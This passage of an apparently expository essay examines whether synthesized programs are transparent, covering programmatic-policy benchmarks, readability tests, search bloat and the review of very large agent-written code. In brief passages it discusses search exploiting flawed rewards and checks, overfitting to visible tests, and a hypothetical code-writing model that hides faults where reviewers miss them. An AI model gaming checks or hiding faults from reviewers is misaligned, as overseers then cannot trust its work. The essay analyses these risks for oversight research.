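In 2025 other researchers disputed what such results show. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, argue that the earlier comparisons had put the networks at a disadvantage. The programs could test only a few facts about nearby cells, such as whether the way ahead was clear, while one of the networks received the whole grid and had to discover which parts mattered. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same few observations as the programs, plus its own last action. The table shows the average reward on small grids and then on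 100 by 100 grids, where 1 is the maximum:

| Task | LEAPS program | Network that sees the whole grid | Simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Add to existing markers | 0.81, then 0.21 | 0.32, then 0.01 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Visit four corners | 0.45, then 0.45 | 0.29, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
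| Collect every marker | 0.45, then 0.00 | 0.90, then 0.00 | 0.59, then 0.04 |

The simple network did at least as well as the LEAPS programs on every task and at both sizes. On at least the first two tasks, the zeros in the middle column show a failure to learn rather than a failure to generalize. The input to that column's network changed size with the grid, so Trivedi and colleagues had to retrain it on the large grids.

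The third task shows that a program does not generalize just because it is a program. The agent has to add a marker wherever it finds one, and a short loop is enough:

```
while the way ahead is clear:
    if there is a marker here, put down another
    move forward
```

This should work on a grid of any width. But the programs LEAPS found lost three quarters of their reward on the larger grid, so they must have depended on something specific to the small one.

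Other tests were less favourable to networks. In one, a car had to leave a parking space with less room than in training. Networks solved 86% of the training cases but only 18% of the tighter ones, while programs solved 26% and 16%. Two of the 30 programs, but none of the 15 networks, solved all 100 tighter cases. Rajabpour and colleagues also designed a maze with few walls, where an agent needs to remember which cells it has visited. A network scored 0.09 even on mazes of the size it had trained on. FunSearch, using an open language model, wrote a standard algorithm, breadth-first search, after 21 rounds, and it scored 1.00 on mazes of both sizes. Breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, so this is more a proof of concept than a fair comparison. Still, one would expect programs to do better on this kind of task, because an exact algorithm exists and is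 hard for networks to learn. In the Karel tasks, much of the programs' advantage came from the observations that people had chosen for them.

### A score that rewarded too much speed

Rajabpour and colleagues also re-examined a car-racing simulator in which programs had finished laps on new tracks and neural networks had crashed. At each moment, a car's reward is

reward = β × v × cos θ − |v × sin θ| − v × |d|

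where v is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the direction of the track, and d is its distance from the centre line. The earlier experiments set β to 1. For a car on the centre line, going faster then earns more reward until the car points 45 degrees away from the track. With β at 0.5, the limit is about 27 degrees, so the car has more reason to slow down in bends.

With the original reward, the networks completed the easier training track in 54 seconds, compared with 61 for the programs. Every network crashed on both new tracks, after an average of 1.6 kilometres on one and 1.9 on the other. With the more cautious reward, only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the training track. Lap times there rose to 77 seconds, but 76% of those 13 networks finished one new track and 69% finished the other. On a harder training track, only four of 15 networks learned to finish, and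 all four finished both of its test tracks.

The original networks had learned to earn reward very well on a track that allowed high speeds, but the reward left out something else the designers wanted, a car that could cope with sharper turns elsewhere. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the programs would have crashed too if the search had optimized them as well as training had optimized the networks. If so, the programs drove safely partly because the search was too weak to exploit the flaw, and a stronger search would remove that protection. AlphaEvolve's exploitation of faulty mathematical checks shows that program search can exploit such flaws.

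### Planning with a property to satisfy

One way to make a score harder to exploit is to replace it with a property that a good program must have, as recent work on planning does. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Researchers usually describe the problem in a formal language that lists every action and its effects.

Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, had a language model write heuristics as Python functions that estimate how far each state is from the goal. With a good enough heuristic, a planner can use hill climbing, which repeatedly moves to a state with a lower estimate and never goes back. It gets stuck if no move leads to a lower estimate. The researchers therefore require that every non-goal state the planner can reach this way has at least one move to a lower estimate.

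The checker tests a heuristic by following such paths through small training problems. If it finds a state where the planner would get stuck, it stops and reports that state, along with the heuristic's estimates for it and for the states one move away. The language model then rewrites the heuristic. This is counterexample-guided synthesis with a language model writing the program.

One example uses a robot arm that moves blocks one at a time. Blocks b1 and b3 have to swap places:

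```
Start        Goal

b1   b3      b3   b1
b2   b4      b2   b4
```

The first heuristic counts two actions for each misplaced block, which gives an estimate of 4 at the start. It subtracts one if the arm is holding a block, and adds two if the held block cannot yet go where it belongs. After the arm lifts b3, the estimate is 4 − 1 + 2 = 5, because b1 still covers the place where b3 should go. Lifting b1 also gives 5. Both possible moves raise the estimate, so the planner stops before making either. The language model's repaired version detects at the start that each block is in the other's way, and adds the two then. The estimate now falls from 6 at the start to 5 after the first move, so the planner can continue.

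Pereira and colleagues tested the heuristics on 900 problems from ten domains, mostly much larger than the training problems:

| Method | Feedback during synthesis | Solved by hill climbing | Solved by a search that can back up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-guided | A state where the heuristic fails | 623 | not given |
| Same loop with a score | Which problem it failed to solve | 412 | 573 |
| Best of 25 heuristics | None | 430 | 573 |
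| A standard hand-designed heuristic | None | 30 | 298 |

The property-guided method needed an average of 3.4 candidates per domain, instead of 25. Evaluating them took about 11 minutes per domain, against 206 hours of processor time reported for the older method. The property-guided method did worse in the block-moving domain, where the best of 25 heuristics solved all 90 problems by hill climbing, while the property-guided ones averaged 77.

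The checker confirmed the property only on the training problems, with a limit of 30 seconds on each. Even so, the planner got stuck only once in 2,700 attempts at the test problems. In all the other failures, it ran out of time.

This is strong evidence that a precise check can do more than a score, but someone has to find a suitable property to check. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that without one, their loop can only rank programs by score. Their property can be checked because the formal description of a planning problem is complete. Nobody can write down every action and effect involved in organising a wedding, so a plan could satisfy every listed rule and still seat the wrong relatives together.

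### Programs that call neural networks

When a task involves perception, the program usually has to call a network. ViperGPT, a system from 2023, answers questions about pictures in this way. A language model writes a short Python program, which calls vision networks to find objects or answer simpler questions. If someone wants to know whether a picture contains more cups than plates, the program might look like this:

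```
def answer(image):
    cups = find(image, "cup")
    plates = find(image, "plate")
    return len(cups) > len(plates)
```

Anyone who knows a little Python can see that the plan is sensible, but the code doesn't show how "find" recognises a plate or whether it will mistake a saucer for one. If each count is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both counts are right only 81% of the time. A person can look at the objects each call returned and see which count was wrong, much as Segerie and Gédéon could see which of their flower detectors had failed, but would have to study the network to learn why.

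Code as Policies, also from 2023, applies the same idea to robots. A language model turns an instruction into code that calls functions for locating objects and moving the robot. Trivedi and colleagues say LEAPS would need similar functions to control real robots. A Karel program can get from the simulator whether the way ahead is clear, but a robot has to detect this with its sensors, perhaps using an object-detection network. Testing is also much slower on a real robot, because a computer can run thousands of Karel programs in the time a robot arm takes to try one, and a bad program could break something.

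The Voyager agent extended code-writing to Minecraft, a game with no fixed task. A language model chose a task, wrote a program for it and revised the program if it failed. Programs that worked went into a library for reuse, as in DreamCoder. DreamCoder compared outputs with known answers, but Voyager relied on a language model to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. This judgement is unusually easy in Minecraft because the game keeps an exact list of what the agent is carrying. A list like that would not show whether a household robot had cleaned a kitchen properly.

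### Replacing a language model with code

Companies already use language models for many routine tasks, and a program that could do the same work would be cheaper and more predictable. The text-game programs in *AutoHarness* cost almost nothing to run, whereas testing two versions of GPT-5.2 on the same 16 games cost about $640, though writing the programs took an average of 89 rounds of revision per game. *AutoHarness* left out nine games in which players talk freely, such as Mafia and Codenames. Those games have winners and so can be scored, but it is hard to imagine a short program that could persuade other players to drop their suspicions.

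Code can also handle just the part of a task that has exact rules. In one chess competition, 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small language model, came from illegal moves. *AutoHarness* had the model write a program for each game that rejects such moves, while the model still chose among the legal ones. The programs prevented every illegal move in 145 games. With their help, the small model won more often than it lost against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of 16 two-player games.

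In *Mockingbird* (Jia, Obinata and colleagues, 2025), a language model acts as a function, taking inputs and returning outputs as ordinary code would. It learns from its mistakes on examples, and can then write a script to replace itself. In one test, the script was right 92.72% of the time and the model 98.18%, so the script made four times as many errors. But the script was about 17,000 times as fast, taking less than a tenth of a millisecond per call instead of 1.3 seconds. That could be a good trade for sorting millions of product reviews, but it would be a bad one for deciding insurance claims.

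The most detailed results for business tasks come from *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the company XY.AI Labs. A language model writes functions of 20 to 50 lines, which fit into templates that people have already tested. Each program must pass a security scan, a syntax check, trial runs and a comparison with known answers. On 400 tasks that involved choosing a function and filling in its arguments, the programs completed 96% without calling a language model. Writing the code used 9,600 tokens, about as many as a language model would use to handle 17 requests directly. Over 1,000 requests, the code used 57 times fewer tokens than the model would have.

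Invoices were harder. The 5,680 in the test set came in formats from hundreds of companies and were often badly scanned. Trooskens and colleagues used ordinary code to manage the process and had it call a language model to extract the information. The combined system got 80.0% of the key fields right, the same as the language model alone. A reader of the code could follow how an invoice moves through the system, but not how the model decided which number was the total.

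The same study shows that an automatic check can be unreliable. The security check on generated code was right in 87.5% of test cases and raised no false alarms, so in the other 12.5% it let unsafe code through.

*Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (2025) describes a more selective approach for collections of documents, in which an agent looks for steps where code could approximate a language model's work. For example, if the relevant facts always appear under a heading such as "Incident Details", a few lines of code can extract those paragraphs. The agent writes a strict version and a broad version, tests both, and keeps the more accurate one. People still need some correct answers to measure accuracy before the code can replace the model.

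### Learned judges

If nobody can write an exact checker, a second neural network can grade the candidates instead. Voyager works this way, and so do Lango and Dušek's agents, which use a language model to check sentences against a database. That check was fairly easy because the model was given the facts. A model grading business strategies or short stories would have much less to check them against.

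A judge that seems accurate can still mislead a search. Suppose one candidate program in 1,000 is right, and a judge accepts every right program but also 1% of the wrong ones. From 100,000 candidates it accepts 100 right programs and 999 wrong ones, so only about one accepted program in 11 is right. Trying more candidates does not improve that ratio, and may worsen it if the search builds new programs from the accepted ones, because the search then produces more variations on whatever made the judge accept wrong programs.

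Better candidate programs help much more. If one program in ten is right, the same judge accepts 10,000 right programs and 900 wrong ones, so about 92% of the accepted programs are right. A stronger language model can therefore make an imperfect judge usable, although the model's wrong programs may also be more convincing.

People can limit the damage by giving a judge little influence, as Imbue did in its search for ARC programs. They can also read the winning program. Readable code is most valuable when passing the check is weak evidence that the program works. For example, if a program grades essays by counting words, a reader can reject it even if the judge rated it highly.

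### ARC-AGI-4 and new ideas

ARC Prize's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, will move closer to this problem. Faisal reports that it is due in the first quarter of 2027 and is meant to test what the organisers call the "invention gap". Its tasks will require new ideas, unlike those in earlier versions, which could be solved with known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation and sketch how AlexNot might be extended to attempt it.

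Such a test will be difficult to score because a new idea has no stored answer to match. ARC's designers know in advance the correct grid for each static puzzle and what counts as winning each game. For a test of new ideas, they could choose problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found, as with AlphaEvolve's mathematical constructions. Otherwise they will need human judges or trained models that can recognise a good idea they have not seen before.

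## Whether programs stay readable as they grow

When a task has no reliable checker, someone has to read the program, and the programs that researchers call readable are mostly short. FunSearch's functions had 10 to 20 lines, and the text-writing programs that two engineers easily traced averaged 168 lines. A system that reasons about many subjects would need far more code, so its transparency would depend on whether programs stay readable as they grow.

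### Measuring readability with language models

Researchers often call a program interpretable without testing whether anyone can interpret it. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, found no systematic tests for policies written as programs, probably because such a test needs people who know both programming and the task. They had language models stand in for the people. Their measure, called LINT, works as follows:

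1. An explainer reads the program and a description of its programming language, then explains in everyday English what the program does.
2. A verifier checks the explanation for programming jargon. If it finds any, the explainer tries again.
3. A reconstructor sees only the explanation and the description of the language, and writes five programs from them.
4. The score is how closely the best of the five behaves like the original, from 0 to 1.

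Without the ban on jargon, an explainer could dictate the code line by line. Even a neural network would then score well, because the explainer could list its weights.

Bashir and colleagues first tried LINT on ten standard problems in the language C, such as sorting and finding prime numbers. GPT-4 rebuilt all the ordinary programs and none of the deliberately unreadable versions, which had won a contest for obscure code. They then took policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game, and added lines that had no effect on play. The table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original:

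| Policies | Nothing added | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a search (10, then 23 lines added) | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| 10 written by people (38, then 71 lines added) | 98% | 92% | 85% |

A randomly chosen policy from the same search matched 73.3% of the original policy's actions. By this measure, 23 useless lines made the explanations of those policies almost worthless.

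LINT takes few resources to run, but Bashir and colleagues did not compare it with human readers, and they say studies of people should remain the standard. A language model may know more about strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the program, or less about an unusual programming language than a human reader does. The researchers also warn against using the score as a search goal, because the explainer might then find ways around the ban on jargon.

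A rebuilt policy can also score highly despite a misunderstanding of the original. In one example, the original policy gives top priority to training workers. The rebuilt policy lacks that priority and behaves the same only because the player cannot build or train anything else early in the game.

### What people can follow

Tests on people have no standard form either. For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), researchers asked people what a formula would return and how it would behave as one variable changed. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, put similar questions about three kinds of small model to 1,000 people. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple sum and said they had tried. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%:

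| Model | Worked out the output | Predicted the output after a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 64% | 62% |
| Very small neural network | 60% | 54% |

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed to run each model. The count depends on the input as well as the model. One decision tree needed 17 operations for one input and 32 for another. People took longer as the count rose, in some cases more than half an hour for a network. Decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle above about 100 operations, but only the networks needed that many, so the difficulty may have come from the type of model.

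Even a short program can take more than a hundred operations. The six-line program that spreads a colour along its row needs 120 on an eight-by-eight grid, counting each comparison and each filled cell as one operation. Someone who understands the rule can skip nearly all of them by glancing at each row and seeing its colour. For all but the smallest programs, people cannot carry out every step, so they rely on understanding what the parts do.

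Naming the parts of a program can also make it slower to read. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of rules about the food and medicine preferences of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often terms recurred. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did. According to Slack and colleagues, more complex rules made people slower in these experiments but not clearly less accurate. Library learning shortens programs by removing repetition and adding concepts, so a shorter program may not be quicker to read, at least until the reader has learned the library.

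People who can follow a model may still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about an apartment.

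People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely to follow its predictions when that would have helped. Seeing a formula also made people worse at catching a large error. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this figure corrected the price less than people who could not.

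Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the last experiment they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference almost disappeared. The result suggests that reviewers need to see the unusual cases as well as the program, although the participants were members of the public and were checking prices rather than reviewing code.

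### Why search produces useless code

The useless lines in the LINT experiment were artificial, but some searches produce such code by themselves. Genetic programming evolves programs by changing them at random and swapping pieces between them. The programs tend to grow without getting much better, which researchers call bloat. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) notes that researchers have known about bloat since the field began.

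One explanation is that useless code protects useful code. Suppose a program has 10 parts that matter, and each generation replaces one part at random. If the program has no other parts, every replacement may break something. If it also has 90 parts that do nothing, only one replacement in ten touches a part that matters, and the program has a 35% chance of keeping all 10 intact for ten generations. Random changes harm programs more often than they improve them, so padded programs have more successful descendants. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) points out that padding also makes a program harder to improve.

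Another explanation for bloat is that the same program can be written in more long ways than short ones. For example, "x + x" can also be written as "x + x + 0" or "x + x + 0 + 0". *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) explains that a search that ignores length therefore drifts towards the longer versions. *Digital Ecosystems* (2009) argues that bloat can affect any search whose solutions vary in length, not just genetic programming.

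A simple way to limit program growth is to prefer the shorter of two programs with equal scores. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) analysed this rule on two simple problems and found that it quickly removed redundant parts. Without the rule, programs grew only moderately on those problems. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) lists other methods, such as limiting program size or removing useless code.

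*Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* cites an experiment in which removing all inactive code in every generation made the search significantly less effective. It may be better to let some inactive code accumulate during the search and simplify the best program afterwards.

### What language models do to code during a search

A language model makes targeted changes, so its programs need less protective padding. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to these programs instead in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*. They recorded 121 searches of 100 rounds each, using four systems similar to AlphaEvolve and five language models on six tasks from mathematics and ten from programming contests. The records contain 10,672 programs, along with their scores, their parents and the prompts that produced them.

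On the mathematics tasks, the best program typically ended up with 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On the contest tasks, which started from much longer programs, neither count changed much. This growth is mild compared with the bloat of genetic programming, but unexplained constants make a program harder to understand, even if a person can still do the arithmetic.

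About 30% of the lines added in a typical run repeated lines that the search had deleted earlier, usually about five rounds before. In one run, the search replaced a line setting a constant to 0.99992 with one setting it to 0.99988, restored the original after a few rounds, then deleted and restored it again. The share of repeated lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. The paper's main text describes these lines as exact copies, but according to its appendix, the count also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing. The share of exact copies may therefore be well below 30%.

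Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to sort the edits into nine types. A person also labeled 200 of the edits, and those labels mostly agreed with the model's. Adjusting constants was the most common type. Edits that made the code more efficient or replaced a core part of the algorithm were rarer but more likely to raise the score. Adding an outside library seemed to help most, but it was the only type on which the person and the model did not agree well.

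Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of the progress came from the constants. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs, had a language model pick out up to eight constants in each, and let an automatic tuner try 24 combinations of values, leaving the rest of the code unchanged. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 mathematics programs, they also compared the tuned version with the best program from the entire run. The tuned version did as well or better in 13 cases. In one case, the full search scored 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886.

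On such tasks, the main idea may already be present in an earlier and often shorter program, and many later changes only adjust its numbers. To make the result easier to understand, a team could stop the search early, study that program and tune it separately. There is also less history to trace than 100 rounds of search would suggest. On mathematics tasks, a chain of about six edits typically connected the starting program to the best one, and most of the other rounds produced versions that did not lead to it.

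However, there may not be a reason for every line of a program. Pelleriti and colleagues reran the prompts behind 36 improvements ten times each, and the language model almost never wrote the same program again. The new programs typically reached 76% of the original score, so much of the improvement did not depend on the exact code.

Long searches also overfitted some programs to the visible tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted programs on at least 30% of the scored contest tasks. On one task, a program that had improved on the visible tests lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden ones, while a different system gained 1,606 points.

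A language model can rewrite code once without making it more complicated. Chacón Sartori and Blum (2025), in *Combinatorial Optimization for All*, asked five models to improve ten standard programs for finding short routes between cities. They measured cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. The original programs averaged 6.95, and the averages for the five models ranged from 5.60 to 7.51. Overall, the model with the simplest code had the weakest results and the model with the most complex code had the best, but some individual rewrites were simpler than the original and performed better.

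### Following a search as it runs

Hundreds of programs are too many for a person to read, even when each one is short. In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight engineers and researchers who had looked at a search with 50 programs. The interviewees felt overwhelmed by code and scores, and could not find the idea behind each program, which was what they most wanted to know. One expert had been pasting programs into ChatGPT to ask what they did.

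Liang and colleagues' tool, EvoMaestro, draws the search as a tree and highlights programs that improved sharply on their parents. A language model summarises the strategies tried so far, answers questions and adds notes to individual lines. Users can suggest a change in plain English, ask the system to merge two programs, or ban one from having descendants. They can let the search run freely or approve it one program at a time.

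One of the paper's co-authors used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over a week, writing no code, on a problem about routing data between computers. He noticed that the leading programs finished within 20 seconds, although the limit was 50. He asked for a version of the best program that kept searching until just before the limit, and this raised the best score from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging the original 44,000-point program with a different one then produced a program that scored 45,000. After more than 200 programs, the best score was 45,800.

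In a separate study, 12 people compared EvoMaestro with the interface of an existing system. On average, they rated their understanding at 6.2 out of 7 with EvoMaestro and 4.65 with the other interface, and they found EvoMaestro less tiring to use. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the search, which may differ from how well they did. Participants rated the chat that explains code highest of all the features, though Liang and colleagues warn that its explanations can be plausible but wrong. Someone who reads only EvoMaestro's summaries has to trust the model that wrote them, whereas the researchers who found the symmetry in FunSearch's program for building cap sets read the code itself and then checked the symmetry separately.

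### Programs of 100,000 lines and more

Coding agents now write much larger programs. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. They produced about 100,000 lines in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel for three types of processor.

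Carlini wrote no compiler code and steered the agents mainly through tests. He judged their code reasonable, but far below what an expert would write. The agents often reimplemented existing functions, so he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Late in the project, new features and fixes frequently broke features that had worked, and he had to add stricter automatic tests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which is now several generations old. Newer models would probably do better, but they can also write more code, which leaves people with more to read.

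A common guideline for careful code review is roughly 200 to 400 lines an hour. At that rate, one person would need 250 to 500 hours, or about six to twelve weeks of full-time work, to read the compiler once. That is three to six times as long as the agents took to write it.

Segerie and Gédéon's estimate for a broadly capable system built from plain code was 100 million lines. Reading that much would take

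100,000,000 lines ÷ 400 lines an hour = 250,000 hours

or 500,000 hours at the slower rate. With 2,000 working hours in a year, this comes to 125 to 250 person-years. A large company could afford that. The 30,000 engineers in Segerie and Gédéon's estimate of the work behind Google's code could finish in one or two days.

However, the code would keep changing. If agents rewrote 10% of it each month, reviewing the changes would take 150 to 300 full-time reviewers. This estimate covers only the time to read each line once, but many faults come from the interaction between two distant pieces of code that each look correct.

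Reviewers may also know less about code that they did not write. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers complete short tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. People who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code. The quiz covered skills that reviewers need, such as reading code and finding errors, but it did not measure how readable the code was.

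### Ways to keep a large program readable

Programmers usually cope with size by dividing a program into modules. Each module has an interface, a short description of the operations other code can call and what they return. Suppose a program of 100 million lines has 10,000 modules of 10,000 lines each, and each interface takes 100 lines. Reading all the interfaces would take 2,500 to 5,000 hours, or at most two and a half person-years.

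The saving holds only if each module does what its interface specifies. In plain code, as in Segerie and Gédéon's flower recognizer, one part can come to depend on a mistake in another.

Regular refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, can remove duplicates and special cases. Simplifying code need not reduce performance, since prompts to simplify usually helped Rodionov's game-playing agent. In one of the searches that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, deleting a phase of the algorithm and adjusting some constants raised the score. Refactoring is harder to automate when the goal is readability, because the shortest code is not always the clearest. FunSearch's researchers learned most from a version of their program that was longer than the original.

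Language models can also easily write documentation for every function. Ordinary tests do not show whether these descriptions are accurate, just as they do not show whether the names LILO gives its functions are accurate. LINT suggests one way to check them: have a second model rebuild each function from its description, then compare the two functions on many inputs. A mismatch would mean that the description is wrong or incomplete, or that the second model failed. A match would be weaker evidence, as the MicroRTS example shows.

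Tests do not require anyone to understand the code, and in Carlini's project they largely replaced human reviewers. But they cover only the cases someone thought to include, and a search can exploit the gaps, as the contest programs that failed hidden tests show. Tests also need reviewing. At SQLite's ratio of 590 lines of tests per line of code, a system of 100 million lines would have 59 billion lines of tests, and nobody could read more than a tiny fraction of them.

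The remaining option is review by other models, which can read code at any scale, but they too do worse on complicated code. In *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) automatically rewrote the programs in four benchmarks to be more complicated without changing their behavior. Thirteen language models then did 35.2% worse on average at tasks such as predicting a program's output and repairing bugs.

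Chen and colleagues kept the rewritten programs readable according to automatic measures, but a person might still find them hard to read. In one example, a function that capitalizes the last letter of a text also starts a separate thread and runs an unrelated statistical test. The extra code resembles the useless code in the LINT experiment and caused similar trouble. Newer models may handle such code better, though the programs they have to review are also growing.

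Review by a model also means that people have to trust the reviewer. Suppose the 100 million lines contain 10,000 serious faults and the reviewing model catches 95% of them. It would miss 500, and a person would have no quick way to find them. If the model that wrote the code were trying to hide something, it might choose the kinds of fault that reviewers miss, and the reviewer could then catch far fewer than 95%. The reviewer is itself a neural network, so people would again depend on a system whose reasoning they can't read, which is the problem readable code was supposed to solve.

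The code still helps when a model reviews it, because the model can back up a reported fault by naming the line and giving an input that triggers the fault. A person can check both in minutes. There is usually nothing comparable to check when the model reports that a module is safe, unless it also supplies a proof.

### Which kinds of transparency fail first

Programs lose simulatability, meaning that a person can work through them by hand, while they are still very short. People may struggle to carry out more than about a hundred operations this way, and even a six-line program can exceed that on a small grid.

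As a program grows, people probably next lose the ability to predict the effects of changing it. Predicting them requires knowing what else relies on the changed code, and the number of possible connections grows faster than the code itself. Carlini's compiler had reached this point at 100,000 lines, when repairs kept breaking other features. Tests can catch many of these effects, but only after the change has been made.

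Decomposability can last much longer as a program grows. A programmer can open one function in a very large system and understand it, provided that its name and interface describe it accurately and the functions it calls do what they appear to do. Decomposability weakens when a search fills the code with tuned constants, or when readers rely on generated descriptions that nobody has checked.

Proofs can stay useful the longest as programs grow, because a computer checks them rather than a person. A proof that a program never writes outside its own folder would be as reliable for a million lines as for a hundred, although finding it could be much harder. A reader would learn very little else from it about what the program does.

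## What a readable program leaves hidden

A short, clear program can come from a system that nobody understands. People who call program synthesis transparent may mean that a person can read the finished program, or that a person can understand the system that wrote it. They often treat these as the same claim, although the evidence for each is very different. Many synthesized programs are readable, but in nearly all the strong systems of 2025 and 2026, a language model wrote the code, and nobody can read a language model's weights the way they can read a program.

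Sometimes a readable program is enough. Google's engineers can work out how AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula ranks any two machines without knowing how the language model came up with it. Understanding the model matters more if it will write many other programs that nobody checks carefully, or if it might be trying to deceive its reviewers.

### Why code is faithful

The argument for reading code is that the computer runs the same text a person reads, whereas a language model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer.

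Suppose someone asks a language model for 17 × 24. The model writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 58, and that the total is 408. The answer is right, but 340 + 58 is 398, so the model can't have reached 408 by adding the numbers it wrote down. A Python program that added 340 and 58 would print 398. It is harder to notice when the written steps are sound but the model reached its answer some other way.

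The Python program and a model's written reasoning also respond differently to edits. If a programmer replaces 58 with 68 in the program, it will print 408, and a reader can predict this from the text. If someone changes a number in the model's reasoning, the model may use the new number, correct it or ignore it.

Even a faithful program can have misleading comments and function names, because the computer ignores comments and attaches no meaning to names. The program's behaviour also depends on the data it reads and any other code it calls. A program of 100,000 lines is much harder to follow than one of ten lines, even though both are equally faithful.

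Written reasoning is still useful for oversight. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers monitor it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They acknowledge that this will miss some misbehaviour and warn that the method may be fragile.

### What the network does while the program runs

How much an inspector can learn depends on whether a neural network is still involved when the program runs. The systems of recent years fall roughly into three groups:

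| Role of the network | Examples | What the code shows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the program, then is removed | AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, Lango and Dušek's text-writing programs, Imbue's ARC programs | Everything the program computes | Why the network wrote it that way |
| Answers calls from the program | ViperGPT, the invoice system in *Compiled AI* | The order of the steps and the limits on them | How the network reaches each answer |
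| Stays in charge and uses code as a tool | Rodionov's game-playing agent, PRO-LONG, The Duck | What each piece of code computes | Why the network ran it and what it will do next |

An inspector gains the most when the network is removed from the finished program. The program will then behave the same way next year, even if the company has changed or withdrawn the language model that wrote it. The inspector does not learn which alternatives the model evaluated or why it produced a particular constant, but can change that constant and test the effect.

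The network is needed again whenever the program has to change. If a coding agent rewrites a program every night, someone who read it in January may know little about what it does in June. The benefit of removing the network therefore depends on how often it is used to change the program and whether anyone reviews those changes.

When a program calls a network as it runs, the code can still guarantee something useful. Here is an invented program that handles requests for refunds:

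```
def refund(message, price):
    if price > 100:
        return "ask a person"
    if model("Does this message report damage?", message) == "yes":
        return "pay"
    return "refuse"
```

A reader can be certain that this program will never pay for an item costing more than 100 without asking a person, whatever the model answers, but can't tell which messages the model will count as reports of damage. Similarly, the programs that kept Gemini from making illegal moves in *AutoHarness* limit the network's choices without explaining them. How much a reader learns depends on how much the code decides by itself. If a one-line program passes every question to a language model, a reader can easily understand the program but learns almost nothing about the answers.

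Agents that choose their own actions are the hardest to inspect through the code they write. Rodionov's agent writes a world model describing the game, but it can act without consulting that model. An inspector could compare the agent's recorded actions with the plans that the world model produced. If they always matched, the world model would be good evidence of how the agent had chosen its moves, although the agent could still depart from the plans in the future.

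### Programs written in English

More people can read programs written in English, like those in Berman's later ARC system, than can read Python. But the network that executes an English program has to fill in whatever the text doesn't specify.

The instruction "spread each row's colour along the row" is clear enough for the invented puzzle, in which every row has at most one coloured cell. If a row contains both a 2 and a 5, the instruction does not specify which colour to use, whereas "max" in the Python version picks the 5. With the English version, the network's weights determine the choice, and a different model, or the same model on another attempt, might choose differently.

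An inspector can still learn more from English instructions than from a model's written reasoning about its own answer. If a second model sees only the instructions and an input grid, as in Berman's system, the instructions must contain enough information to produce the right output. People can also give the same instructions to several models, and any disagreement would point to unclear wording. These tests can show whether the instructions work, but not how each model interprets them.

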